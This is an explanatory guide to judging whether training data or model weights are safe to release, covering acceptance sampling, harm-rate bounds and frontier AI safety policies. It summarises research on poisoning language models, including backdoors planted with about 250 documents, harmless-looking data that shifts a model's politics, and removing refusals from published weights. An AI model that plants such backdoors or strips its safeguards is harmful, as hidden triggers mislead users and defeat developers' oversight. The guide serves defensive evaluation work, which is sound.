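# How to decide whether training data or model weights are safe to release or use

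## What is being decided when data or weights are released

Before a developer trains an AI model on a dataset, deploys the model or offers it for download, someone has to decide whether the data or the model is safe enough. That person usually sees only a small part of what matters, because no one can read ten million documents or the answers a model has yet to give. Factory inspectors have dealt with a version of this problem for most of a century by accepting or rejecting whole shipments after examining a few items from each. Much of their method carries over to AI, but some harmful data looks harmless when each item is examined separately, and a published model stays in circulation whatever its developer later learns about it.

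### Batches, weights and checkpoints

A large language model is a program that produces text after learning patterns from many examples. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of the model's simple processing units affects the next. When the model makes an error on a training example, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open release, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights, and the computers and software to run them, has the model.

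A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Developers save many during a run. They can test a checkpoint while training continues, or resume training from it later.

A batch is a defined collection of training items that the developer accepts or rejects as a whole; quality engineers call it a lot. (Programmers also use "batch" for the small group of examples that the training algorithm handles in a single step, which is a different thing.)

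The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then run pre-training, the long first stage of training on very broad material. Post-training then refines the model for use, partly through fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. The developer then builds the model into a product, deploys or releases it, and monitors what happens. A gate is a point in this process where data or a model may go forward only if it meets a stated criterion. The obvious places for a gate are before a batch of data enters training, before a model goes into service, and before anything becomes public.

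Suppose a developer has a batch of 10 million documents and will use it to train a model that answers 1 million queries a day. At one minute per document, reading the whole batch would take one person about 83 years of full-time work, so the developer has to judge the batch without reading all of it. The developer needs to estimate the harm rate, which is the fraction of items in a batch, or of a model's outputs, that are harmful under a stated grading rule. The grader who applies the rule may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or another language model. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, the batch would contain 1,000 harmful documents, and the model would give 100 harmful answers a day.

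### Undoing the decision

A developer who finds out that it trained on a bad batch can discard the model, remove the batch and train again. This can be slow and expensive. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can spend less by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the batch entered training, but no such checkpoint exists if it shuffled the documents through the entire run. Continuing to train on clean data is cheaper but a poor remedy. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried it on a model with a deliberately planted behaviour in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The behaviour faded slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the data.

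Serving a model means keeping its weights on computers the developer controls and answering the queries users send. The developer can withdraw the model, replace it or add a filter, but it cannot take back answers already given. In the running example, a fault that makes one answer in 10,000 harmful would produce 700 harmful answers if it went unnoticed for a week. Other people may also have used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation that doesn't require access to the weights.

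Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute them without the developer's knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that there is no way to roll back all the copies or ensure that each one receives a safety update. A developer that later finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but the faulty one stays available.

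The same holds for a published dataset, except that a third party can sometimes remove the harm even though the copies remain. If a dataset contains a working password, the service it belongs to can cancel the password, which makes the string in everyone's copy useless. Nobody can remove the harm from a private medical record or an illegal image this way.

The same evidence can therefore be enough to justify training on a batch of data but not publishing it. The order of steps also matters, because a developer that serves a model for some months before publishing its weights can still act on what it learns in that time, although it learns little about what other people will do with the weights once they can alter them.

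### From a sample to the whole

Inferring from a sample to a whole means examining some items and then making a claim about all of them, including the unexamined ones. The claim is only as reliable as the method used to choose the sample. If the developer picks documents at random, with every document in the batch equally likely to be selected, the sample differs from the batch only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. If the developer instead reads the first 1,000 documents in the file, those may all come from one website, and no calculation can correct for that.

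A batch can contain harmful documents even when a sample from it contains none. Suppose 10,000 documents in a batch of 10 million are harmful, or one in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 37% of the time. A clean sample therefore only lets the developer conclude that the harm rate is probably no higher than some limit, and a larger clean sample lowers that limit.

A larger sample does not help the grader find a kind of harmful document that it cannot recognise. The conclusion also applies only to the collection that the sample came from. This is manageable for a batch of data, because the batch is in storage and the developer can sample from all of it. For a model, the collection consists of queries that people have not yet sent. Last month's queries are a guide to next month's only to the extent that users keep asking similar things in similar ways, and Bengio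 and colleagues warn that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the world or what risks it will carry there.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate that relies on partial evidence will sometimes give the wrong result. A false pass accepts a batch or model that is over the limit, and a false stop rejects one that is acceptable. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives the corresponding quality-control terms as consumer's risk and producer's risk, named after the party that suffers. With a fixed amount of testing, a stricter criterion gives fewer false passes but more false stops. To reduce both, the developer has to test more or grade better.

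The developer notices a false stop at once, because it has lost a batch of data or several weeks. It can then test further, clean the data and try again. When the gate blocks the publication of weights, researchers and smaller organisations also go without a tool they could have used safely. Still, these losses are usually limited. A false pass tends to stay hidden, because people rarely re-examine what they have accepted. The harm falls largely on people who had no part in the decision, and it grows as the data or weights are used more.

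Suppose that rejecting a safe batch (a false stop) costs $200,000, and that accepting one that is over the limit (a false pass) costs $10 million, roughly the price of retraining a modest model. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the batch is over the limit. Accepting the batch then costs p × $10 million on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × $200,000. These are equal when p is about 2%, so the developer should accept the batch only if p is lower than that. If the developer publishes the data instead, and a false pass would do $200 million of irreversible damage, the break-even point drops to about 0.1%. That is a twentieth of the earlier threshold, for the same documents and the same sample.

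### Four kinds of hazard

Whether a test can work depends on how the harmful items cause harm, and "the batch is 0.01% harmful" can describe very different situations.

A share-dependent hazard grows with the proportion of harmful items in the batch. Unsafe images in an image generator's training data are an example. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) put the same 96,000 unsafe images into collections of 1 million and nearly 8 million. The model trained on the smaller collection, where unsafe images made up a larger share, produced unsafe images more often. Random sampling suits this hazard well because it estimates the proportion of harmful items. Diluting the batch with harmless material reduces the hazard.

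Diluting harmful items with clean data does not protect against a count-dependent hazard, which needs only a roughly fixed number of harmful items, however large the batch. The usual example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a query contains a particular trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents, and that number was enough for both their smallest model and their largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In the batch of 10 million, 250 documents are one in 40,000, so a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them more than 97% of the time. The developer has to search specifically for such documents or control who can contribute them.

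A single-item hazard is one where even one item is too many, such as an illegal image or a working password. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reported 11,908 working credentials in one archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on. About one page in 1,000 contained at least one. If the developer's batch resembled that archive, about 10,000 of its documents would contain working credentials. A random sample of ordinary size would probably reveal the problem, but it could not show that every password had been removed. To show that, the developer must check every item automatically. Such a check is practical only when the harmful content has a recognisable form. Credentials do, and software can confirm a suspected one by trying to log in with it.

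The remaining kind of hazard, a pattern hazard, comes from many items together, none of which looks harmful alone. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on 200 answers to economics questions. Each answer was factually defensible and acceptable to a content filter, but all leaned the same way politically. The model's views then shifted on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the answers never touched. A grader could read all 200 answers and correctly pass each one, so to detect the hazard, the developer has to train a model on the data and examine that model.

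Even then, whether a dataset is safe can depend on what it is mixed with. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes 5,000 training examples that had no visible effect when a model trained on them alone, but produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed in 100,000 harmless examples of the same type. Diluting suspect data can therefore make some hazards worse, and testing that data by itself can miss them.

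These four categories describe harms, and one batch may carry all of them. Even if a random sample shows that at most a small share of the text is abusive, somebody may still have planted 250 documents in the same batch.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Judging a model, unlike judging a document, involves distinguishing capability from propensity. Capability is what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get it to do it, while propensity is what it tends to do in actual use. A model may be able to write working malware and yet refuse nearly every request for it. The image generators of Friedrich and colleagues show how much the two can differ. The generators were trained on different shares of unsafe images, but given ordinary prompts, all of them produced about 1% unsafe pictures. They differed only on prompts designed to provoke unsafe output, so a developer who tested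 only with ordinary prompts would have rated them equal.

Testers also have to gather evidence of capability and propensity differently. One success is enough to establish a capability, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Propensity is a rate, so measuring it takes many trials. Even a single query has to be tested repeatedly, because language models ordinarily choose their words partly at random and may answer harmfully a query they refused before. The query risk is the probability that a model's answer to a given query, drawn at random, is harmful. Even with a query risk of one in 100,000, the example model would give a harmful answer about every ten days if users sent that query 10,000 times a day.

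A developer that serves a model from its own computers can base much of its safety decision on propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, provided that the tests include users who press it for harmful answers. The developer controls the filters and can watch for attempts to get round them. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Before publishing, a developer therefore has to ask what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals, and a low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is weak evidence about that.

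## Setting the limit before testing

A developer should decide what it will tolerate before it sees any test results. By then it has paid for the training and may have announced a launch date, and it can usually find a way to interpret the results that justifies release. The limit also has to be specific enough that a test result could violate it. "Safe for public use" is too vague because it doesn't specify how many harmful answers would be too many.

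### What a criterion has to contain

A criterion that data or a model can fail specifies the hazard, the unit counted, the rule for grading each unit, the highest tolerable level, and the acceptable chance of passing something that exceeds that level. The hazard should be narrow. If "harmful content" covers both insults and instructions for making a poison, any single limit will be too strict for the insults or too loose for the poison instructions.

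The unit may be a document, an answer, a conversation or a whole task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why the choice matters, using a figure Anthropic published for Claude 2. Four of the 328 prompts Anthropic tested drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, which is 1.2% of prompts (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have drawn between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response in the sample was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

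The chance of harm grows with the length of a conversation or task. If each answer independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about one in 500 20-answer conversations will contain a harmful answer. At the same rate per step, a software agent would take a harmful step in about one in 20 tasks that need 500 steps. An agent may also do something harmful through steps that each look harmless, so the grader should judge the agent's whole task.

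The grading rule determines what counts as harm, such as whether a poison recipe counts if one step is wrong, or whether an answer counts if it begins with a refusal but then gives the information anyway. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the grading rule, how testers try to elicit harm and the attacker they have in mind, as well as on the model. A grader that counts more answers as harmful will report a higher rate for the same model. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore means little until the developer has written the grading rule.

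The permitted chance of a false pass is commonly 5%, so a model exactly at the limit would pass one time in 20. The share of accepted models that are over the limit can be much higher. Suppose that 95 of every 100 models tested are at or just over the limit, and the other five are safely under it. If all five safe models pass, along with about five of the 95, then about half of the models the developer accepts are at or over the limit.

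### From tolerable harm to a tolerable rate

A developer should base the tolerable level on harm to people. Suppose the developer in the running example decides to tolerate one harmful answer of a certain kind a year. At 1 million queries a day, its model answers 365 million queries a year, so the limit is one harmful answer per 365 million queries, or about 2.7 per billion.

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of p, the chance of finding none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n tests with no harmful answers, statisticians can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n (the zero-failure bound). To show that the model meets the limit, the developer would need about 1.1 billion tests without a harmful answer, as many queries as the model would receive in three years. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless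 answer in 100,000 would still leave about 11,000 flags for people to check.

The developer can loosen the limit if it knows how often a harmful answer leads to an injury. Suppose it wants to avoid more than one serious injury a year, and that one harmful answer in 1,000 causes one, because most users ignore the advice or check it. The model may then give 1,000 harmful answers a year. The limit rises to 2.7 in a million, and 1.1 million clean tests are enough. This limit depends on the figure of one in 1,000, so the developer needs evidence for that too.

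The developer can also test a narrower set of queries. If only one query in 1,000 asks about doses of medicine, a limit of one dangerous dose a year applies to 365,000 queries rather than 365 million. The developer again needs only about 1.1 million tests with no dangerous dose, provided that every test asks about doses and the model doesn't give dangerous doses in answer to other queries, such as a request for a story.

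A rate derived this way holds only for the traffic it assumes. If use grows tenfold, the same model gives ten harmful answers a year instead of one, so the criterion should include the volume above which it no longer applies. Developers cannot calculate such a rate for published weights because they do not know how many queries people will run on their own copies, so the limit usually has to be on capability instead.

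For the running example, a set of criteria might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hazard | Unit | Grading rule | Tolerable level | Permitted chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive text in the batch | Document | Threatens or demeans a person or group | 1 in 1,000 documents | 5% |
| Planted backdoor | Document | Pairs a trigger phrase with the planted behaviour | 25 documents, however large the batch | 1% |
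| Working passwords | Password | Logs in successfully | None after a scan of every document | 0.1% for each password |
| Political slant spread over many documents | Model trained on the batch | Shift on a fixed questionnaire, compared with a model trained without the batch | 2 percentage points | 5% |
| Dangerous doses of medicine | Answer to a question about doses | Would injure someone who followed it | 2.7 in a million | 5% |

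### How much evidence the costs demand

The choice of 5% is arbitrary. The developer can instead derive a threshold from the losses its two possible errors would cause, and Kaur gives the formula. Let L be the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false stop. Let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe, meaning the probability, as judged before the test, that it is over the limit divided by the probability that it is not.

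A test result changes these odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, written Λ. It is the probability of getting that result from an unsafe model, divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. Clean results come more often from safe models, so they have a ratio below 1 and lower the odds. Comparing average costs, as in the earlier calculation of the 2% break-even point, shows that the developer should accept the model only if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L. Since those odds equal O × Λ, the developer should accept when

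Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × O)

A smaller τ (tau) requires stronger evidence. In the running example, a false stop costs $200,000 and a false pass costs $10 million, so L is 50. If about one batch in five has been over the limit, O is 0.25 and τ is 0.08. A clean result must then be at least 12.5 times less likely from a bad batch than from a good one. If the developer publishes the data and a false pass would do $200 million of damage, L is 1,000 and τ drops to 0.004.

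To turn τ into a number of tests, the developer also has to say what a good batch looks like. If a bad batch has a harm rate of p and a good one has r times that rate, the number of clean tests required is approximately −ln τ / (p × (1 − r)). With p at one in 1,000 and a good batch at half that rate, the developer needs about 5,050 clean documents before training and about 11,000 before publication. (A good batch would produce a clean sample of 5,050 only 8% of the time, so in practice the developer would draw a larger sample and allow a few harmful documents in it.)

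Treating a false pass as 20 times as bad has only about doubled the sample, because the size depends on the logarithm of τ. Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the sample by ten. Kaur gives the example of a regulator that considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. It would need 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. People who disagree about how bad a disaster would be may therefore still roughly agree on how much to test, but a disagreement about the tolerable harm rate changes the number of tests far more.

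The usual 95% standard is a special case of this formula, in which a safe model never does harm and L × O is 20. A developer that starts from even odds and thinks a false pass is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop should set a considerably stricter standard.

The formula's weakness is that L and O are judgements. If L is 50 and the developer believes that fewer than one batch in 51 is bad, τ is greater than 1 and under the formula the developer should accept the batch without testing. A confident developer can use this to justify not testing, so Kaur's reporting template includes L and O beside the result. L also depends on whose losses count. Because a false pass mostly harms other people, a developer that counts only its own losses will set L too low.

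Kaur also runs the calculation in reverse, to find which limits no feasible test can support. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, and a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. For a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by less than half. The limit of 2.7 in a billion is about 5,000 times lower than that. A developer that sets such a limit should accept from the start that a clean test won't be enough to show the model is safe, and should name the other evidence it will rely on.

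### Absolute and relative limits

A limit of one harmful answer a year is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on how other models behave. Many developers would find it easier to require that a new model be no worse than the previous one, because then they wouldn't have to decide how much harm is tolerable.

Requiring only "no detectable worsening" from one model to the next takes more testing than setting a fixed limit. By Kaur's calculation, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1% four times in five. By contrast, 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Testing with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, would detect the difference between the two models only about 23% of the time. The rule would therefore usually allow a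 model with double the harm rate, and the developer would then compare the next release with that worse model. After five undetected doublings, the harm rate would be 32 times that of the first model.

Drift can occur even with perfect measurement. If each release is allowed to be 10% more harmful than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as harmful as the original. The developer can prevent this by comparing every release with the same reference model, or by adding an absolute cap.

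Another kind of relative limit uses what people can already obtain as its baseline. The argument is that if a search engine provides the same help, withholding a model prevents little harm and deprives everyone of the model's benefits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most severe risks, compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. Fixing the date matters because it keeps the baseline from rising whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model. If the baseline is whatever is available today, each developer can release a slightly more dangerous model than the last, without any single release accounting for the total increase in danger.

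OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

When a single item can cause harm, the natural limit is zero. Only a scan of every item can test that limit, so in practice zero tolerance means that the developer scans every item, removes whatever the scan finds, and measures the scanner's sensitivity on planted examples. Some harmful items can still remain. If a batch contains 10,000 working passwords and the scanner catches 99.9% of them, about ten are left. The developer should state how many harmful items the scan is expected to miss, which depends on the scanner's sensitivity.

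### What developers have published

METR, the research organisation that first proposed safety policies for frontier AI, counts twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describes their purpose as keeping risk at "an acceptable level". The best-known policies define that level with capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

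OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical means a new kind of danger, such as software that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets numerical pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but these only indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't define this standard as a probability. *OpenAI rewrote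 its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

This framework is overdue for replacement. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. No rewritten version had appeared by the start of December, so the April 2025 version remains in force.

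OpenAI has published parts of a newer approach in the meantime. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines from September under which developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and would set specific thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

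Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, relies even more openly on judgement. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. The recommendations call for a "strong argument" that risk is limited. For example, if a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

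The policy contains some numbers, mainly on the automation of AI research. It sets a threshold that is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed at least partly because of that automation. These figures determine when stronger precautions apply, but not how much risk may remain once those precautions are in place.

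Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly uses the idea of risk acceptance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes how the company aims to comply with the Code and with California's frontier AI law. For each systemic risk (a risk of severe and widespread harm), OpenAI's process is to define capability tiers, test which tier a model has reached, add a safety margin and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The tiers for cyberattacks and weapons are similar to the High and Critical thresholds. Those for loss of control are largely exploratory, and OpenAI has not yet defined any for manipulation.

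Here severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Both documents define how large an event must be to count but give no maximum probability for it, so the final step, deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable, is a judgement.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that other people can check them. If a developer commits to fewer than one harmful answer in 100,000 and measures three in 100,000, anyone with the results can see that the model failed. An outsider cannot easily show that an argument was not strong. Anthropic concedes part of this. It says developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Fixed thresholds also let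 other people plan. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version broke promises many had relied on when making important decisions, and describes the policy's basic design principle as flexibility.

One argument for relying on judgement rather than a fixed limit is that developers know too little in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions will be enough. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities also keep improving, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A pass mark set two years ago might now measure the wrong thing. A limit such as one catastrophe in a million years may also look rigorous even though no available test could show that a model meets it.

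Competition can also make fixed limits hard to keep. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. A company that foresees this may abandon its limit just when the limit starts to constrain it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. This is a reasonable argument for admitting that a limit has changed, but a weaker one for having no limit at all, because a company can state the level of risk it considers acceptable and report openly when it exceeds it.

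Shared limits would address the competitive problem more directly. In late November 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one common metric. Perplexity scores would be hard to dispute afterward, but they measure general ability, so someone would still have to decide how much harm a model at each level might cause.

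The case for a fixed number is stronger for most of the hazards in the running example, because the developer can count abusive documents or dangerous doses and run enough tests to learn whether it has met the limit. It cannot do that for catastrophes, so it has to rely on judgement. It can still decide in advance on the baseline year, the results that would block a release, who makes the decision and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out. If a developer adopted this as a rule before testing, it would have to show that a model was below the threshold before treating it as safe.

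## Testing a random sample and judging the whole batch

In the running example, the criterion for abusive text allows one abusive document in 1,000, with a 5% chance of a false pass. To apply it, the developer draws documents at random, has a grader count the abusive ones, and accepts the batch if the count is no higher than a number chosen beforehand. Quality engineers call this acceptance sampling and describe a plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c, the most failures the sample may contain.

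### From telephone parts to annotated data

ASQ, the American society for quality engineers, credits Harold Dodge with originating acceptance sampling. He worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone system that used many mass-produced parts. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost.

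Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, consider a lot of 1,000 parts and want at most a 10% chance of accepting it if 3% of the parts are defective. The inspector can examine 75 parts and allow no defects, or examine 170 and allow up to two. Both plans protect the buyer equally well. But if the factory's output is usually 0.45% defective, the first plan wrongly rejects 29% of lots and the second only 4%. Somebody must then examine every remaining part in a rejected lot, so the plan with the larger sample needs fewer inspections overall, an average of 205 per lot against 340.

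Dodge and Romig assumed that people could inspect the whole lot whenever a sample failed, and that inspectors never overlooked a defect. Reading the rest of a failed batch would take the developer decades, so it has to discard the batch, divide it or clean it with software. The developer's graders also make mistakes.

The US Army and Navy drew up sampling tables in the 1940s. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, these tables and research at Columbia University led in 1950 to a single military standard, MIL-STD-105, which national and international standards bodies later adopted. Its last version, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), lists "data or records" among the things an inspector can sample. The department cancelled the standard in 1995, but the civilian versions remain.

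The standard is mainly for a series of batches from one supplier. Inspection starts at a normal level. The inspector switches to a stricter plan as soon as two of the last five batches have failed, and returns to the normal one after five consecutive passes. If five batches fail under the stricter plan, inspection stops until the supplier corrects the cause. A developer that buys a new delivery of text every month could use the same rules.

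The tables are easy to misuse for a safety limit. To find a plan, the inspector looks up an "acceptable quality level", a defect rate that the plan will usually accept. If a developer wants to stop nearly all batches with a defect rate of one in 1,000 and looks up that rate, it gets a plan that passes most of them. The Department of Defense also limits the tables to levels of one in 10,000 or higher and calls them unsuitable for defects measured in parts per million.

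Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied acceptance sampling to annotated data, meaning text or images that people have labelled for training or testing a model. A mislabelled item counts as a defective part. They report that sample sizes in most annotation projects are chosen without justification and are often too small. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 estimates the error rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rate itself.

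### How many clean documents it takes

The zero-failure bound of 3/n is an approximation, and the exact sample size comes from the same reasoning. Each document drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, where p is the harm rate, and a batch at the limit should produce n clean documents no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false pass, excluding a rate of one in 100 takes 299 clean documents, excluding one in 1,000 takes 2,995, and excluding one in 10,000 takes 29,956. At a minute per document, a grader would need about 5, 50 and 500 hours. Each document count is close to 3/p, where p is the rate to exclude, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Lowering the chance of a false pass to 1% raises the count for one in 1,000 from 2,995 to 4,603.

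When the sample contains failures, the developer can still calculate an upper limit on the harm rate. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. With k failures in n tests, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures drops to 5%. Software calculates it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With no failures, the limit equals the zero-failure bound. For a large sample and a low rate, one failure raises the limit from about 3.0/n to 4.7/n, two raise it to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n. A developer that finds two abusive documents in 3,000 has observed a rate of one in 1,500, but can only exclude rates above about one in 475 with 95% confidence.

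Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the bell curve, but it fails when harms are rare. If the sample contains no failures, the interval has zero width, as though the developer had proved that the batch contains no harmful documents. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the simpler interval for this reason. The paper tests control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works, and accepts the software only if the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its failure rate is below the buyer's threshold.

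### Allowing a few failures

A plan that excludes a rate of one in 1,000 has a known probability of accepting a batch at that rate, but most batches will have some other rate. A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the probability of accepting a batch at every possible true rate, and NIST describes it as the main tool for comparing plans. The table shows points on the curves for three plans that each accept a batch with a rate of one in 1,000 about 5% of the time.

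| True harm rate | 2,995 documents, no failures allowed | 4,743 documents, one allowed | 6,295 documents, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The three plans differ in how often they wrongly stop good batches. A batch with a failure rate of one in 10,000 is ten times better than the limit, but the plan that allows no failures stops it 26% of the time. The plan that allows one failure stops it about 8% of the time, and the plan that allows two stops it about 3% of the time. The plans that allow failures use larger samples to make up for the added leniency.

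In the running example, a false stop costs $200,000. For a batch with one bad document in 10,000, switching from the first plan to the third means reading 3,300 more documents, which takes 55 hours, and saves about $47,000 on average. The larger sample is clearly worth the money if most of the developer's batches are that clean. If they usually have only one bad document in 100,000, the smaller sample stops just 3% of them, and the extra reading saves about $6,000, which may not cover the graders' pay.

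Klie and colleagues describe a search that the developer can use to find the right plan. The developer first picks a good failure rate, here one in 10,000, and a bad one, here one in 1,000. It wants to accept a batch with the good rate at least 95% of the time and a batch with the bad rate at most 5% of the time. If the plan allows no failures, the sample must be at least 2,995 to meet the condition for the bad rate and at most about 510 to meet the condition for the good rate. No sample size meets both conditions, so the developer tries allowing one failure. The sample must then be at least 4,743 and at most about 3,550, which is also impossible. With two failures allowed, any size from 6,295 to about 8,180 works, and the developer picks the smallest.

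No plan of reasonable size separates batches just above the limit from those just below it. A batch at one in 2,000 is acceptable, yet all three plans reject it more than half the time. Klie and colleagues call the range between the good rate and the bad rate the indifference zone, because the person choosing the plan should be willing to accept either result for a batch in that range. A developer that does not want to reject a batch at one in 2,000 has to move the good rate closer to the limit and test a larger sample.

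### When the size of the batch matters

For a share-dependent hazard, the sample's absolute size matters, although people often expect it to be a fixed percentage of the batch. To exclude a rate of one in 1,000, the developer needs about 2,590 clean documents from a batch of 10,000 and about 2,995 from a batch of 10 million. The smaller batch needs slightly fewer because the grader has read about a quarter of it, so only the rest is uncertain. Klie and colleagues, who use the exact formula for sampling without replacement, likewise found that enlarging a batch beyond 1,000 items changed the required sample only a little.

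When a hazard depends on the number of harmful documents rather than their share of the batch, the developer needs to examine a fixed percentage of the batch. If it examines a random fraction f, it misses each harmful document with probability 1 − f, and misses all D of them with a probability of about (1 − f)^D. As few as 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If D stays at 250 while the batch grows, the sample has to grow in proportion to keep the same chance of catching at least one.

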